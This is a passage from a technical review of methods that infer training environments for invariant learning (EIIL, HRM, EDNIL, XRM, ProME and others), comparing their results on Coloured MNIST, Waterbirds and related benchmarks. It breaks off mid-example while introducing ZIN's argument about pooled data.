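If the reference model uses only colour, EIIL's ideal split of Coloured MNIST puts the images whose colour matches their class in one environment and the rest in the other. The consequences of this split are calculated from the probabilities used to build the dataset, not measured on a split that EIIL produced.

The two original environments have 25,000 images each, with colour agreement of 0.9 and 0.8. The ideal split has about 42,500 images in the first environment and 7,500 in the second. If we match its first environment to the original one with the higher agreement, the labels coincide for 90% of the images in that environment and for 20% of those in the other. The overall match is

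$$\frac{0.9+0.2}{2} = 55\%,$$

while random labels would match 50%. The table compares the ideal split with the original environments and with a split by class. Its last column gives the IRMv1 penalty for the predictor that uses only colour and assigns probability 0.85 to the class it suggests.

| Division | Match with original labels | Colour agreement in each part | Shape correct in each part | Penalty on colour |
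|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original environments | 100% | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.015 |
| Colour agrees or disagrees | 55% | 1.0 and 0.0 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 2.24 |
| Class | 50% | 0.85 and 0.85 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0 |

The gap in colour agreement rises from 0.1 to its maximum of 1.0, and the penalty on colour becomes about 150 times larger. Shape remains 75% accurate in both parts because the random flips that determined the colours were independent of the digits. The ideal split therefore meets both requirements for a useful environment, and it meets the second far better than the original labels do. Once colour is known, the original labels provide 0.010 nats of information about the class, while the ideal split provides 0.42, all the remaining uncertainty.

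The new environments also change how much each image counts. IRM adds the average losses of the two environments, so the 7,500 images whose colour disagrees with their class have the same total weight as the other 42,500. With these weights, colour agrees with the class exactly half the time, so it is useless as a predictor even without the penalty ($\lambda = 0$). With the original environments, $\lambda$ had to exceed roughly 19 before using shape gave a lower objective than using colour.

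Creager and colleagues separated the effect of weighting the inferred environments equally from the effect of the penalty on Adult-Confounded, a census dataset in which race and sex are the spurious features. IRM with random environments scored 17.6% on the test set. Using EIIL's environments without the penalty raised the score to 69.2%, and adding the penalty raised it to 79.8%. Equal weighting therefore produced more than 80% of the gain. They chose the settings by evaluating on test data, so the scores are optimistic.

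### Results on three datasets

The main results compare EIIL with ERM and with a method that uses the supplied environment labels. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and measure | ERM | EIIL | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, test accuracy | 13.8 | 68.4 | 65.5 (IRM) |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 60.3 | 78.7 | 84.6 (group DRO) |
| CivilComments, worst group | 61.6 | 67.0 | 69.8 (group DRO) |

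On Coloured MNIST, the inferred environments did slightly better than the original ones, but the lead is small compared with the standard deviations over ten runs, which were 2.7 points for EIIL and 2.3 for IRM. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) repeated the comparison with two versions of IRM and found gains of 0.5 and 1.8 points from EIIL's environments, within the variation between its five runs. EIIL seems to match the supplied labels on this dataset, but these results don't show that it beats them. Matching them is still notable because EIIL's environments, if they are close to ideal, agree with the supplied ones little more often than chance.

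A model trained on greyscale images, which cannot use colour, scored 72.6%. Replacing the ERM reference with a hand-coded model that predicts from colour alone gave 68.0%. That reference should yield the ideal split, so better environments would probably not have closed the rest of the gap. A likelier cause is the final training stage, for which Creager and colleagues kept the default settings of the original IRM experiment.

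For Waterbirds, they passed the inferred environments to group DRO. Most of the landbirds on water and waterbirds on land ended up in the same environment, although EIIL never used the background labels. Accuracy on the worst group rose by 18 points, about three quarters of the gain from group DRO with the correct labels. The share is smaller when compared with the result of Sagawa and colleagues, who reached 90.5% using the correct labels and their group-size adjustment.

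The CivilComments result needs a different explanation. The groups there depend on which identities, such as religions or genders, a comment mentions. Creager and colleagues tuned the reference model along with the other settings, choosing those that gave the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. They report in an appendix that the selected reference model was a constant classifier, which gives every comment the same prediction. Its errors are all the comments of the other class, so the inferred environments were identical to the class labels. The gain of 5.4 points came from group DRO giving more weight to the class with the higher loss, so it is not evidence about whether a model's errors can reveal a shortcut. IRM could not have used these environments.

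### When the reference model learns the right feature

EIIL needs a reference model that has learned the shortcut, and ordinary training does not always produce one. Creager and colleagues tested this on Coloured MNIST by varying the class-label noise, the share of images whose class contradicts the digit (normally 25%). When the noise is below 15%, shape predicts the class better than colour does.

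With more than 20% noise, EIIL matched or exceeded IRM with the supplied labels. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, ERM did well because it learned shape, but EIIL failed. Replacing the reference with the hand-coded colour model restored EIIL's performance at every noise level, so the reference model caused the failure, not the later stages.

This failure can reverse the roles of shape and colour. Suppose 5% of the class labels are flipped and the reference model uses only shape. Its errors are then exactly the images with flipped labels, so EIIL puts those in one environment and the rest in the other. Shape is always wrong in the first environment and always right in the second, while colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in both. IRM's objective therefore favours discarding shape and keeping colour. Nothing in the procedure distinguishes this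 case from the one where it succeeds, which is an example of a general limit, discussed later, on what can be learned from pooled data.

Creager and colleagues found the same dependence in a simulated regression problem, where they controlled how much the reference model relied on the spurious feature. EIIL beat IRM with the supplied environments only when that reliance was high.

A reference model can also be too accurate. If it fits every training image, as the ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues does, it makes no errors that EIIL can use to split the images into environments. On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues trained the reference model for one epoch, or one pass through the data, and found that longer training made EIIL perform worse. They suspect that the network relies most on the background early in training, before it learns the harder examples.

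Someone who does not know the shortcut has no obvious way to choose when to stop training the reference model. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* held out 10% of the Waterbirds training data for validation, so the validation data had the same shortcut as the rest. EIIL scored 95.8% on this data with a reference model trained for 500 steps and 94.7% with one trained for 100, but the 500-step model led to much worse test results. In the paper's main comparison, the 18-point gain disappeared, with EIIL scoring 68.6% on waterbirds on land and ERM 72.8%. The standard deviation for EIIL was 5.4 points, so it may not really be worse than ERM.

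The two Waterbirds experiments differ in several ways, including the network and the training data. One important difference is that Creager and colleagues took their group DRO settings from Sagawa and colleagues, who had chosen them using validation data with many minority examples. Creager and colleagues suggest choosing the reference model by its worst-group accuracy on validation data, where such data exist. This requires group labels for validation instead of training, and in later experiments, described in the next section, EIIL's accuracy fell when those labels were withheld.

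### Alternating between environments and model

EIIL infers its environments once, so an unsuitable reference model affects every later step. Two later methods revise the environments as the invariant model improves. Creager and colleagues had tried alternating between updating the environments and updating the model but found no benefit.

*Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) addresses the problem that supplied environments can be too coarse. In its example, a classifier must tell cats from dogs, and both the background and the photographer's signature are spurious features. In one training environment, 90% of the cats are in water with Irma's signature, and the rest are on grass with Eric's. In the other, 90% are in water with Eric's signature, and the rest are on grass with Irma's. The proportions are reversed for dogs. Comparing the two environments reveals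 that the signature is spurious, because its association with each animal reverses, but the background predicts the animal equally well in both. Dividing each environment into its 90% and 10% parts reveals that both features are spurious, although no supplied environment label was false.

Their method, HRM, finds such parts by clustering. The centre of each cluster is a small regression model $f_j$ that predicts the target from the features currently thought to be spurious, $\Psi$. An example belongs to cluster $j$ with probability

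$$P(e_j \mid \Psi, Y) = \frac{\pi_j\, h_j(\Psi, Y)}{\sum_k \pi_k\, h_k(\Psi, Y)},$$

where $h_j$ measures how well $f_j$ predicts that example's target and $\pi_j$ is the cluster's overall weight. Two examples with identical inputs can therefore belong to different clusters if their targets differ.

HRM starts by treating every feature as potentially spurious. It clusters the data, selects the features whose relation to the target is stable across the clusters, and then clusters again using only the remaining features. Liu and colleagues tested this loop on simulated data in which 95% of the examples came from one environment and 5% from another with the opposite correlation. In one typical setting, the mean error over ten test environments was 0.510 for ERM, 0.507 for EIIL and 0.456 for IRM with the true labels. HRM's error was 0.488 after one round and 0.449 after repeated rounds, so most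 of its advantage came from revising the environments.

In a second simulation, where the target produced the spurious features, EIIL did much worse than ERM. Its error was 0.075 in the first training environment, where ERM's was 0.290, but 1.884 in the hardest test environment, where ERM's was 0.689. A model that relied more heavily on the spurious features would show this pattern, as in the calculation with 5% noise, but Liu and colleagues did not examine what the reference model had learned. HRM's error stayed between 0.31 and 0.33 in all ten environments.

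These tests suit HRM, which selects among individual columns of data and assumes that each column is either invariant or spurious. A pixel is neither, so HRM cannot handle images directly. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) uses kernel regression to extend HRM to learned features, but this requires a lot of computation on large datasets. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* also found the kernelized method unstable in its experiments. On Coloured MNIST, using 5,000 images, the method averaged 58.0% with a standard deviation of 11.5 points.

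### A network with one head per environment

That 2023 paper introduces its own method, EDNIL, which replaces the clusters with a neural network. A shared encoder $\Psi$ feeds several output layers, or heads, one for each environment. Each head $f^e$ predicts the class, and an example goes to the head that predicts it best:

$$P(e \mid x, y) = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\ell(f^e(\Psi(x)), y)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{e'} \exp\!\big(-\ell(f^{e'}(\Psi(x)), y)/\tau\big)}.$$

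A smaller $\tau$ makes the assignments sharper. On Coloured MNIST, one head can learn that red means class 1 and another that red means class 0, which produces the ideal split.

This network's training objective has three terms. The first makes each example fit one head much better than the others. The second penalizes mutual information between the environment and the class, which rules out the split by class. The third keeps the current invariant model's loss similar across environments, so that the heads do not separate the data by a feature that model already uses. Training alternates between this network and the invariant model, which is trained with IRM on the latest environments.

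The second term matters most. Removing it lowered accuracy on Adult-Confounded, with the correlations reversed at test time, from 77.5% to 41.3%, about the same as ERM's 40.7%. Removing the third term lowered accuracy to 72.5%, so feedback from the invariant model helped here too. EIIL scored 70.2%, and IRM with oracle environments scored 78.8%.

Requiring the environment to be independent of the class assumes that the shortcut fails equally often for each class. This is true of Waterbirds, where waterbirds make up 23% of the images whose background matches the bird and 23% of those whose background does not. If the shortcut failed more often for one class, the second term would penalize the correct split.

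The Waterbirds experiment also included IRM trained on that ideal split, which was 77% accurate as a copy of the background annotation. The figures are accuracies on waterbirds on land:

| Method | Environments | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 72.8% |
| EIIL | Inferred once | 68.6% |
| EDNIL | Inferred repeatedly | 78.6% |
| IRM | Background matches bird or not | 83.2% |

IRM benefits from the division that the theory recommends, beating ERM by ten points. EDNIL obtained more than half of this gain without any group labels, even for tuning, although its standard deviation of 4.3 points makes the exact share uncertain. On Coloured MNIST with 20% class-label noise, where a model that classified perfectly by shape would score 80%, EDNIL and IRM with the ideal split both reached 75.2%, while EIIL reached 63.1%.

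The gains were smaller on SNLI, a natural language inference dataset in which a model can often predict the answer from the second sentence alone. On test examples where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, ERM scored 52.6%, EIIL 51.7% and EDNIL 54.5%. IRM reached only 56.9% with environments built around the shortcut, so even perfectly inferred environments would have improved accuracy little.

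### Minority examples in an ERM model's clusters

A simpler method keeps the ordinary ERM model but uses its internal features instead of its errors. In *Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments*, Le, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025) apply K-means with eight clusters to the features from the layer before the output. On Coloured MNIST, 99.99% of the images in a cluster shared its main colour, while only 85% shared its main class. The images in a cluster's minority class are therefore almost exactly those whose colour disagrees with their class.

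Le and colleagues collect these minority images into one environment. The other contains the same images plus an equal number from the majority classes, so colour agreement is about 0 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. The environments overlap and omit most of the training data, so they don't partition it and can't sensibly be scored against the original labels. IRM trained on them still reached 68.0% test accuracy, about the same as the published figures for EIIL (68.4%) and for IRM with supplied labels (66.9%). ERM trained on the balanced set alone reached 65.7%, which again suggests that most of the improvement comes from rebalancing.

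Because these environments contain far more disagreement than agreement, a model could do well on the standard test by learning to predict the opposite of what colour suggests. Creager and colleagues had seen this happen with Learning from Failure, another method, whose accuracy was 15.0% in training and 90.0% at test. Le and colleagues checked for it by varying colour agreement at test from 0.9 to 0.1. IRM's accuracy stayed largely constant, while the accuracy of ERM trained on the same images rose as disagreement became more common.

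They present the method as placing no restrictions on the reference model, in contrast to EIIL. Their experiments do not establish this, because they measured the clusters only where colour predicted the class better than shape did. If the ERM model had learned shape, its clusters would probably have followed shape, and the minority images would have been those with flipped class labels.

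## Splitting data by held-out mistakes: XRM

EIIL works only if its reference model stops training at the right moment. Just Train Twice (JTT), which also relies on a first model's errors, has the same problem. Researchers usually choose when to stop by using human group labels in a validation set. Cross-risk minimization (XRM), first released in 2023, does not need those labels because it uses a network's mistakes on examples the network has not trained on and so cannot have memorized.

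### When to stop the first model

Han and Zou, in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, describe JTT in four steps:

1. Train an identification model $f_{\text{id}}$ with ERM.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies, $\{(x,y) : f_{\text{id}}(x) \neq y\}$, and treat them as the minority groups.
3. Give these examples more weight in the training data.
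4. Train a second model on the reweighted data, again with ERM.

Step 2 of JTT separates correct predictions from errors, as EIIL's ideal split does, but JTT does not pass environment labels to IRM or group DRO.

As with EIIL, a first model that fits every training image leaves no errors to split the data by. If its training stops too early, its errors include many images that it has not learned yet. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier methods of this type reached 79% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the first model stopped at exactly the right point, and 68% otherwise.

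If the validation examples have human group labels, a practitioner can find that point by trying several stopping times and keeping the one with the best worst-group accuracy. The table compares worst-group accuracy (%) with and without these labels. MultiNLI is a natural language inference dataset.

| Method | Validation group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
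| EIIL | Yes | 78.7 | 77.8 | 70.0 | 67.0 |
| EIIL | No | 64.5 | 41.7 | 64.7 | – |
| JTT | Yes | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 64.3 |
| JTT | No | 71.2 | 48.3 | 65.1 | 51.0 |
| ERM | No | 66.4 | 54.3 | 67.9 | 67.2 |

Without the validation labels, JTT loses 15.5 points on Waterbirds and 32.8 on CelebA, and EIIL loses 14.2 and 36.1. Both then do worse than ERM on CelebA and MultiNLI. Pezeshki and colleagues ran ERM themselves but took the EIIL and JTT figures from earlier publications, so small differences in the table mean little, but the losses on CelebA are much too large to dismiss for that reason.

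JTT's average accuracy on CelebA was higher without the validation labels (95.9%) than with them (88.0%), so a practitioner who looked only at the average would have preferred the model that failed on the worst group.

Pezeshki and colleagues object that relying on human group labels defeats the purpose of discovering environments. A small set of group-labelled examples is also enough to refit the last layer of an ordinary network, as deep feature reweighting (DFR) does. *ProME* lists published DFR results of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, both better than JTT achieved with its validation labels.

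### How XRM works

XRM randomly splits the training examples between two networks, called twins. Each twin trains only on its own half, so it can make an independent prediction for every example in the other half.

At each training step, XRM may also change the labels. Let $K$ be the number of classes and $p$ the probability that the held-out twin gives to its preferred class. XRM replaces the example's current label with that class with probability

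$$\left(p - \frac{1}{K}\right)\frac{K}{K-1}.$$

With two classes, this probability is $2p-1$. A twin with 50% confidence ($p = 0.5$) never replaces a label, while one with 95% confidence does so with probability 0.9. The replacement has no effect if the twin's prediction already matches the label.

Suppose the first twin's half of the data includes a waterbird on land. In the second twin's half, most birds on land are landbirds, so the second twin confidently predicts "landbird", and XRM will probably change the label to match. The first twin now trains on the image as a landbird, which removes one of the exceptions that might have trained it to use the bird instead of the background. It associates land with landbirds more strongly, and its predictions spread this association to the labels in the second twin's half. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an "echo chamber". A label can change back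 if the held-out twin later becomes confident in the original class.

XRM is designed to make the twins worse on minority examples. Ideally, they would classify every majority image correctly and every minority image incorrectly. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is around 62%, so ordinary twins would classify many minority images correctly, and XRM would group those images with the majority.

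XRM chooses the learning rate and other settings by counting the labels that differ from the originals at the end of training. For each experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues tried ten combinations of settings, discarded any that misclassified an entire class, and kept the one with the most changed labels. On Waterbirds, this count correlated strongly with the worst-group accuracy of group DRO trained afterward. In a separate test of learning rates and weight penalties, the combination with the most changes gave a worst-group accuracy of 87.3%, and quite different settings gave nearly the same result.

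This criterion replaces the human labels with the assumption that the twins rely more on a shortcut when they confidently contradict the class labels more often. The assumption fits Waterbirds well, which has one strong shortcut that networks learn quickly. However, the number of contradictions does not show which feature the twins are using, and XRM fails on versions of Coloured MNIST where the quickly learned feature is the right one.

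Finally, XRM compares the twins' predictions, $\hat y^a$ and $\hat y^b$, with the original class $y$:

$$e(x,y) = \mathbb{1}\big[\hat y^a(x) \neq y \ \text{ or }\ \hat y^b(x) \neq y\big].$$

An example goes into environment 1 if either twin gets it wrong and into environment 0 if both get it right. The same rule can label the validation set, which neither twin has trained on. Group DRO's settings can then be tuned using these inferred groups, so the whole procedure runs without human group labels.

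Pezeshki and colleagues report that XRM needs both the held-out data and the label changes. They also tested its mechanism on Dominoes, a dataset in which each image has a handwritten digit above a picture of clothing or a vehicle. The digit matched the class in 99% of the training images but did not help predict it in the test images. The twins' outputs depended strongly on the digit and hardly at all on the lower picture, whereas an ERM model used both. When the lower picture showed clothing, group DRO reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy using XRM's labels and 85.3% using the correct ones, compared with 50.7% for ERM.

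### The same groups from different environments

On Waterbirds, XRM changed the labels of almost only minority images, and the twins misclassified no landbirds on land. Its environments are therefore close to EIIL's ideal split, which matches only 77% of the background labels.

For group DRO, however, the ideal split is equivalent to the background labels, because the method combines the environment with the class. A waterbird with a mismatched background is a waterbird on land, and a landbird with a mismatched background is a landbird on water, so both divisions produce the same four groups. This holds whenever the class and the spurious feature are both binary. IRM does not divide environments by class, so for IRM the two divisions remain different.

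### Human labels and XRM labels

Pezeshki and colleagues trained group DRO with three kinds of labels on seven datasets. In the first column, the groups are the classes. All figures are worst-group accuracies (%), averaged over ten runs and measured on the human-annotated groups.

| Dataset | Classes only | Human labels | XRM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3 | 86.5 | 88.1 |
| CelebA | 68.4 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
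| MultiNLI | 68.6 | 73.4 | 72.1 |
| CivilComments | 66.6 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| Coloured MNIST | 9.9 | 10.1 | 69.7 |
| MetaShift | 72.5 | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| ImageNetBG | 78.3 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Average | 61.6 | 70.1 | 78.1 |

XRM's eight-point lead over the human labels comes entirely from Coloured MNIST. Without that dataset, the averages are 70.3% for classes only, 80.1% for human labels and 79.5% for XRM. XRM still achieves more than 90% of the improvement that human labels give over classes only, without using any human annotation.

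The human environment labels in Coloured MNIST are accurate, but they do not help group DRO, because colour predicts the class better than shape does in every group. The resulting model scores about 10% at test, where colour agrees with the class 10% of the time. XRM puts images whose colour disagrees with their class in separate groups, and a colour-based model fails on all of them. IRM reached 66.9% with the same human labels, but Arjovsky and colleagues used the test environment to choose its settings. XRM's 69.7% is more impressive because Pezeshki and colleagues did not.

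The differences were smaller on the other datasets. XRM's labels did slightly better than the human ones on Waterbirds and clearly worse on MetaShift, an image dataset. The MetaShift gap was 2.8 points, well above the standard deviations of about 1 point. All three kinds of labels gave the same accuracy on ImageNetBG, so that result can't be used to compare their quality.

XRM's labels did less well with simpler methods. On Waterbirds, giving more weight to small groups produced 87.3% with human labels and 82.0% with XRM's. Subsampling, which discards examples until every group is the same size, produced 87.1% and 77.7%. Given these gaps, XRM probably did not recover the four groups exactly. Either it put some images in the wrong groups, or its validation labels led to poorer settings.

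The worst failure was subsampling on CivilComments, where accuracy was 71.1% with human labels and 44.6% with XRM's. Using only the class labels gave 65.4%. Pezeshki and colleagues do not explain the drop, but subsampling may well amplify errors in the inferred groups. It makes the groups equal in size, so half of the remaining comments are ones a twin misclassified. Some of those may be ambiguous or mislabelled rather than exceptions to a shortcut, and subsampling also discards many of the comments that could have outweighed them.

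XRM's advantage over other inference methods is also smaller than the paper suggests. The text calls JTT the second-best method without group labels, averaging 58.9% on four datasets to XRM's 80.4%. But the paper's table lists 79.8% for BAM (bias amplification), which gives each training example an extra variable to absorb shortcuts that the network learns quickly. BAM did better than XRM on Waterbirds and CivilComments and worse on CelebA and MultiNLI. A third method, Learning to Split, also did well, but one run on Waterbirds took 20 hours, compared with 10 minutes for XRM on the same type of processor.

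### XRM labels on DomainBed

The five DomainBed datasets in this experiment are a different kind of test because the model must classify images from a source absent from training. XRM receives the other sources mixed together and always divides them into two environments, however many sources there were. Pezeshki and colleagues used the environment labels with CORAL, which aligns the features of different environments. The table gives accuracy (%) averaged over the held-out sources.

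| Dataset | ERM | CORAL, human labels | CORAL, XRM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.97 | 77.87 | 77.66 |
| PACS | 83.35 | 84.99 | 83.81 |
| OfficeHome | 65.47 | 67.74 | 67.01 |
| TerraIncognita | 47.02 | 48.51 | 49.60 |
| DomainNet | 31.69 | 41.97 | 35.87 |

Training with XRM's labels gives accuracy within 1.2 points of training with human labels on the first four datasets, and higher accuracy on TerraIncognita. But human labels improved on ERM by only 1.3 points on average across these four, which leaves little room for inferior labels to do worse. On DomainNet, human labels raised accuracy by ten points, and XRM's labels achieved about 40% of that gain. DomainNet has six sources and 345 classes, so XRM's two environments may be too coarse a division of the five training sources, but the experiment did not test this.

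For PACS, Pezeshki and colleagues held out the photographs and compared XRM's environments with the other three sources: art, cartoons and sketches. They measured agreement within each class using normalized mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated labels and 1 for a perfect match. Agreement ranged from 0.37 for houses to 0 for dogs, all of which XRM put in one environment. Despite this weak match, CORAL's accuracy on its worst held-out source was 77.3% with XRM's labels, close to the 77.7% with human ones. Accuracy was only 71.6% with random labels and 72.6% with ERM, so the gain came from how XRM divided the images.

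The two worst-source scores come from different sources, so they are less alike than they appear. Compared with ERM, XRM's labels raised accuracy on sketches from 72.6% to 79.2% but lowered it from 80.7% to 77.3% on cartoons and from 84.7% to 81.9% on art. Human labels raised accuracy on sketches without reducing it elsewhere. These results have no error bars.

### When the class labels are wrong

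Methods based on errors treat a misclassified training example as an exception to a shortcut, but the example may have the wrong class label. If someone labels a landbird on land as a waterbird, a model that relies on the background will predict "landbird" and appear to be wrong. The algorithm can't distinguish this image from a real waterbird on land.

Like XRM, CrossSplit, a 2023 method for training with incorrect class labels, trains two networks on separate parts of the data. But it treats a confident mistake on a held-out example as evidence that the class label is wrong, whereas XRM assumes the label is correct. The mistake alone is not enough to determine which interpretation is correct.

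Even a low rate of label errors can leave a small group with more mislabelled examples than correct ones. Suppose 10% of the class labels in the Waterbirds training set flip at random. About 350 landbirds on land would then be labelled "waterbird", while only about 50 of the 56 real waterbirds on land would keep that label. A model that predicted perfectly from the background would flag all 400, and seven in eight of them would be mislabelled landbirds. Group DRO would have the same problem even with correct background labels if it formed its groups from the observed classes, because its group "waterbirds on land" would contain the same 400 images.

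Coloured MNIST has even more class-label noise, but the noise does not cause this problem because the colour is based on the final label, after any flip. A model that uses colour makes mistakes where the colour disagrees with the final label, whether or not that label matches the digit. In the Waterbirds example, the labels change after each bird has been given its background, so ordinary images with changed labels look like exceptions.

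Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, measured the damage by flipping different shares of the class labels in Waterbirds and comparing four methods. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) refits a network's last layer with more weight on high-loss examples. KNN-RAD corrects class labels using similar examples, and POTER is their own method. The figures are worst-group accuracies (%).

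| Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| AFR | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
| POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |

At 30% noise, AFR and group DRO both do worse than ERM did on the original data (62.6%). Group DRO was given group labels for training, so the problem is not limited to methods that infer groups. An algorithm that concentrates on high-loss examples will also concentrate on mislabelled ones. Jo and colleagues did not test JTT or XRM with added noise. Both are probably vulnerable, because JTT upweights every error and XRM favours settings that produce many confident disagreements, but the size of the effect is unknown.

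POTER replaces errors with similarity to trusted examples. It builds a reference set mainly from minority examples in the validation data, then uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Each training example $i$ receives a score $f_i$, which is higher when extra weight on that example would make the training data harder to match to the reference. Its training weight is

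$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-f_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-f_j/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ controls how much the weights vary. POTER compares examples only within the same observed class. A landbird labelled "waterbird" is therefore compared with real waterbirds on land, and because its features do not resemble theirs, it receives little weight.

Label noise can also be concentrated in the minority groups. If 60% of the 56 waterbirds on land are labeled "landbird", only about 22 still have labels that conflict with their background, and a model that uses the background will classify the rest as landbirds, in agreement with their wrong labels. In a test with 60% noise in both minority groups of Waterbirds, KNN-RAD fell to 7.5%, while POTER still reached 78.3%. POTER's robustness depends on validation examples with correct class and group labels, which XRM was designed not to need.

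### Comparing two datasets

Han and Zou's own method, GIC, uses a second dataset to check whether a feature is spurious. It trains a classifier whose predictions $\hat y_s$ are meant to represent the spurious feature, using the objective

$$\min \ H(y, \hat y_s) - \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y \mid \hat y_s)\,\|\,P_{\text{comp}}(y \mid \hat y_s)\big).$$

The first term, the cross-entropy, rewards predictions that match the class in the training data. The second measures the difference between two distributions and rewards predictions whose relation to the class changes in the comparison dataset. When the comparison data have no class labels, GIC uses the examples' features instead.

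The second term gives GIC some evidence that ordinary training errors lack, but the two datasets must contain the groups in different proportions. Otherwise, GIC reduces to ERM. Han and Zou used unlabelled validation data for the comparison. This suits Waterbirds because its validation set lacks the shortcut, whereas a random sample held out from the training data would contain it.

### Dividing examples at the median: ProME

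*ProME* (August 2026) builds environments from the model it is currently training, so it needs no separate reference model. After a short period of ordinary training, it averages the features of each class to obtain a prototype, $\mu_0$ or $\mu_1$. It then calculates how much closer each example's features $\Phi(x)$ are to the prototype of its own class than to the other:

$$s(x,y) = \cos(\Phi(x), \mu_y) - \cos(\Phi(x), \mu_{1-y}).$$

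Examples with scores at or below the median form one environment, and the rest form the other. Training then continues with penalties, including the IRM penalty, for differences between the environments. Because the split is at the median, both environments contain examples even if the model makes no mistakes.

Splitting the data into equal halves also limits how much the environments can differ. Waterbirds has 240 exceptions among 4,795 training images, so even if all of them are in the lower half, they make up only 10% of it. The background would then agree with the class in 90% of one environment and 100% of the other, compared with 0% and 100% in EIIL's ideal split. *ProME* reports that 68% of the images in its low-score environment are exceptions, which is impossible for the training set. The 68% probably refers to the test images in the accompanying plot, where exceptions are much more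 common.

The final model reached worst-group accuracies of 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments, an average of 87.0%. The best competing method with the same access to validation labels averaged 83.9%, and XRM with group DRO, which used no group labels, averaged 83.1%. These figures come from separate publications that used different experimental conditions.

*ProME*'s controlled experiments suggest that the environments contribute little to its final accuracy. Its second stage discards the classifier and fits a new last layer on validation data, weighting each human-labelled group equally. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) on Waterbirds before and after this step for four versions of the first stage.

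| First stage | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity scores from the current model | 78.9 | 90.3 |
| Losses from the current model | 81.2 | 91.6 |
| Similarity scores from a fixed earlier model | 69.0 | 90.6 |
| Current model, no penalty | 73.0 | 90.7 |

Before refitting, using scores from the current model instead of a fixed model improved performance by ten points, and removing the penalty lowered it by six. Both differences disappeared after refitting. On CivilComments, the gap between the best and worst versions shrank from 10.0 points to 0.3. The improvement over earlier methods must therefore come mainly from something these versions share.

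The human labels in the validation set matter much more on Waterbirds. With the first stage unchanged, refitting the last layer on training data with supplied group labels gave 73.8%, while refitting it on the validation data gave 92.5%. The training set contains only 56 waterbirds on land, too few to train a reliable classifier on features that the network has already fitted to those same images. On CelebA, whose smallest training group has 1,387 images, the difference was less than two points.

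### Generating environments: Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery

An environment can also come from changing the data. Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, apply transformations such as rotating a digit or changing how often colour agrees with the class. Each setting $\gamma$ of the transformation defines an environment $e(\gamma)$, and the method learns a distribution $\Pi$ over these settings while it trains the model:

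$$\min_{f,\,\Pi} \ \mathbb{E}_{\gamma \sim \Pi}\big[R^{e(\gamma)}(f)\big] + \eta\, \mathcal{P}(f, \Pi) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\Pi \,\|\, \Pi_0).$$

The second term is the penalty of an existing method such as IRM or CORAL, and the third penalises large departures of $\Pi$ from a fixed starting distribution $\Pi_0$. The environment labels cannot be wrong, because the algorithm chose each transformation. But someone must decide which transformations to allow, and that choice can reveal the shortcut. To vary colour agreement in Coloured MNIST, a researcher has to know that colour is the feature to change.

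The adaptive version of IRM reached 72.3% on Coloured MNIST, compared with 66.8% for IRM with the original environments. IRM did just as well (72.2%) when Matymov and colleagues chose two more contrasting environments by hand, with colour disagreeing with the class in 20% and 80% of the images. In the learned distribution, colour disagreed with the class in about 35% of images on average, so shape was the better predictor even without the IRM penalty, at 75% compared with 65% for colour.

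Matymov and colleagues say that the learned value maximizes the IRM penalty, but the objective they give *minimizes* it, along with the average loss. Nothing in that objective favours difficult environments. When they removed the KL term, average disagreement fell to 20%, which made colour more reliable again, and test accuracy dropped to 67.5%. The starting distribution therefore seems important for keeping the environments useful.

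On rotated digits, IRM trained on two angles and scored 65.8% on its worst test angle, while the adaptive version scored 94.2%. This gain was larger because the adaptive version had learned a nearly uniform distribution over all the rotations, including the three absent from IRM's training data.

On Waterbirds, the adaptive version of group DRO and ordinary group DRO both scored 78.0% on the worst group with a ResNet-18, a small image network. With the larger ResNet-50, the adaptive version scored 87.8% and ordinary group DRO scored 86.0%. This difference is weak evidence of an improvement, because Matymov and colleagues took the 86.0% from an earlier paper instead of training both versions under the same conditions.

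## What pooled data cannot reveal: ZIN and four versions of Coloured MNIST

EIIL and XRM both assume that a network learns the shortcut more readily than the invariant feature. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable when the only data are inputs and class labels pooled from several environments. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that such data are always compatible with more than one choice of invariant feature. They propose using an additional variable, such as the time or place of each observation, to choose between them.

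### Two processes with the same pooled data

The example has two binary features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a binary class $Y$ whose values are equally common. The table gives the probability of each combination in the pooled data.

| | $X_2 = Y$ | $X_2 \neq Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1 = Y$ | 0.6375 | 0.1125 |
| $X_1 \neq Y$ | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |

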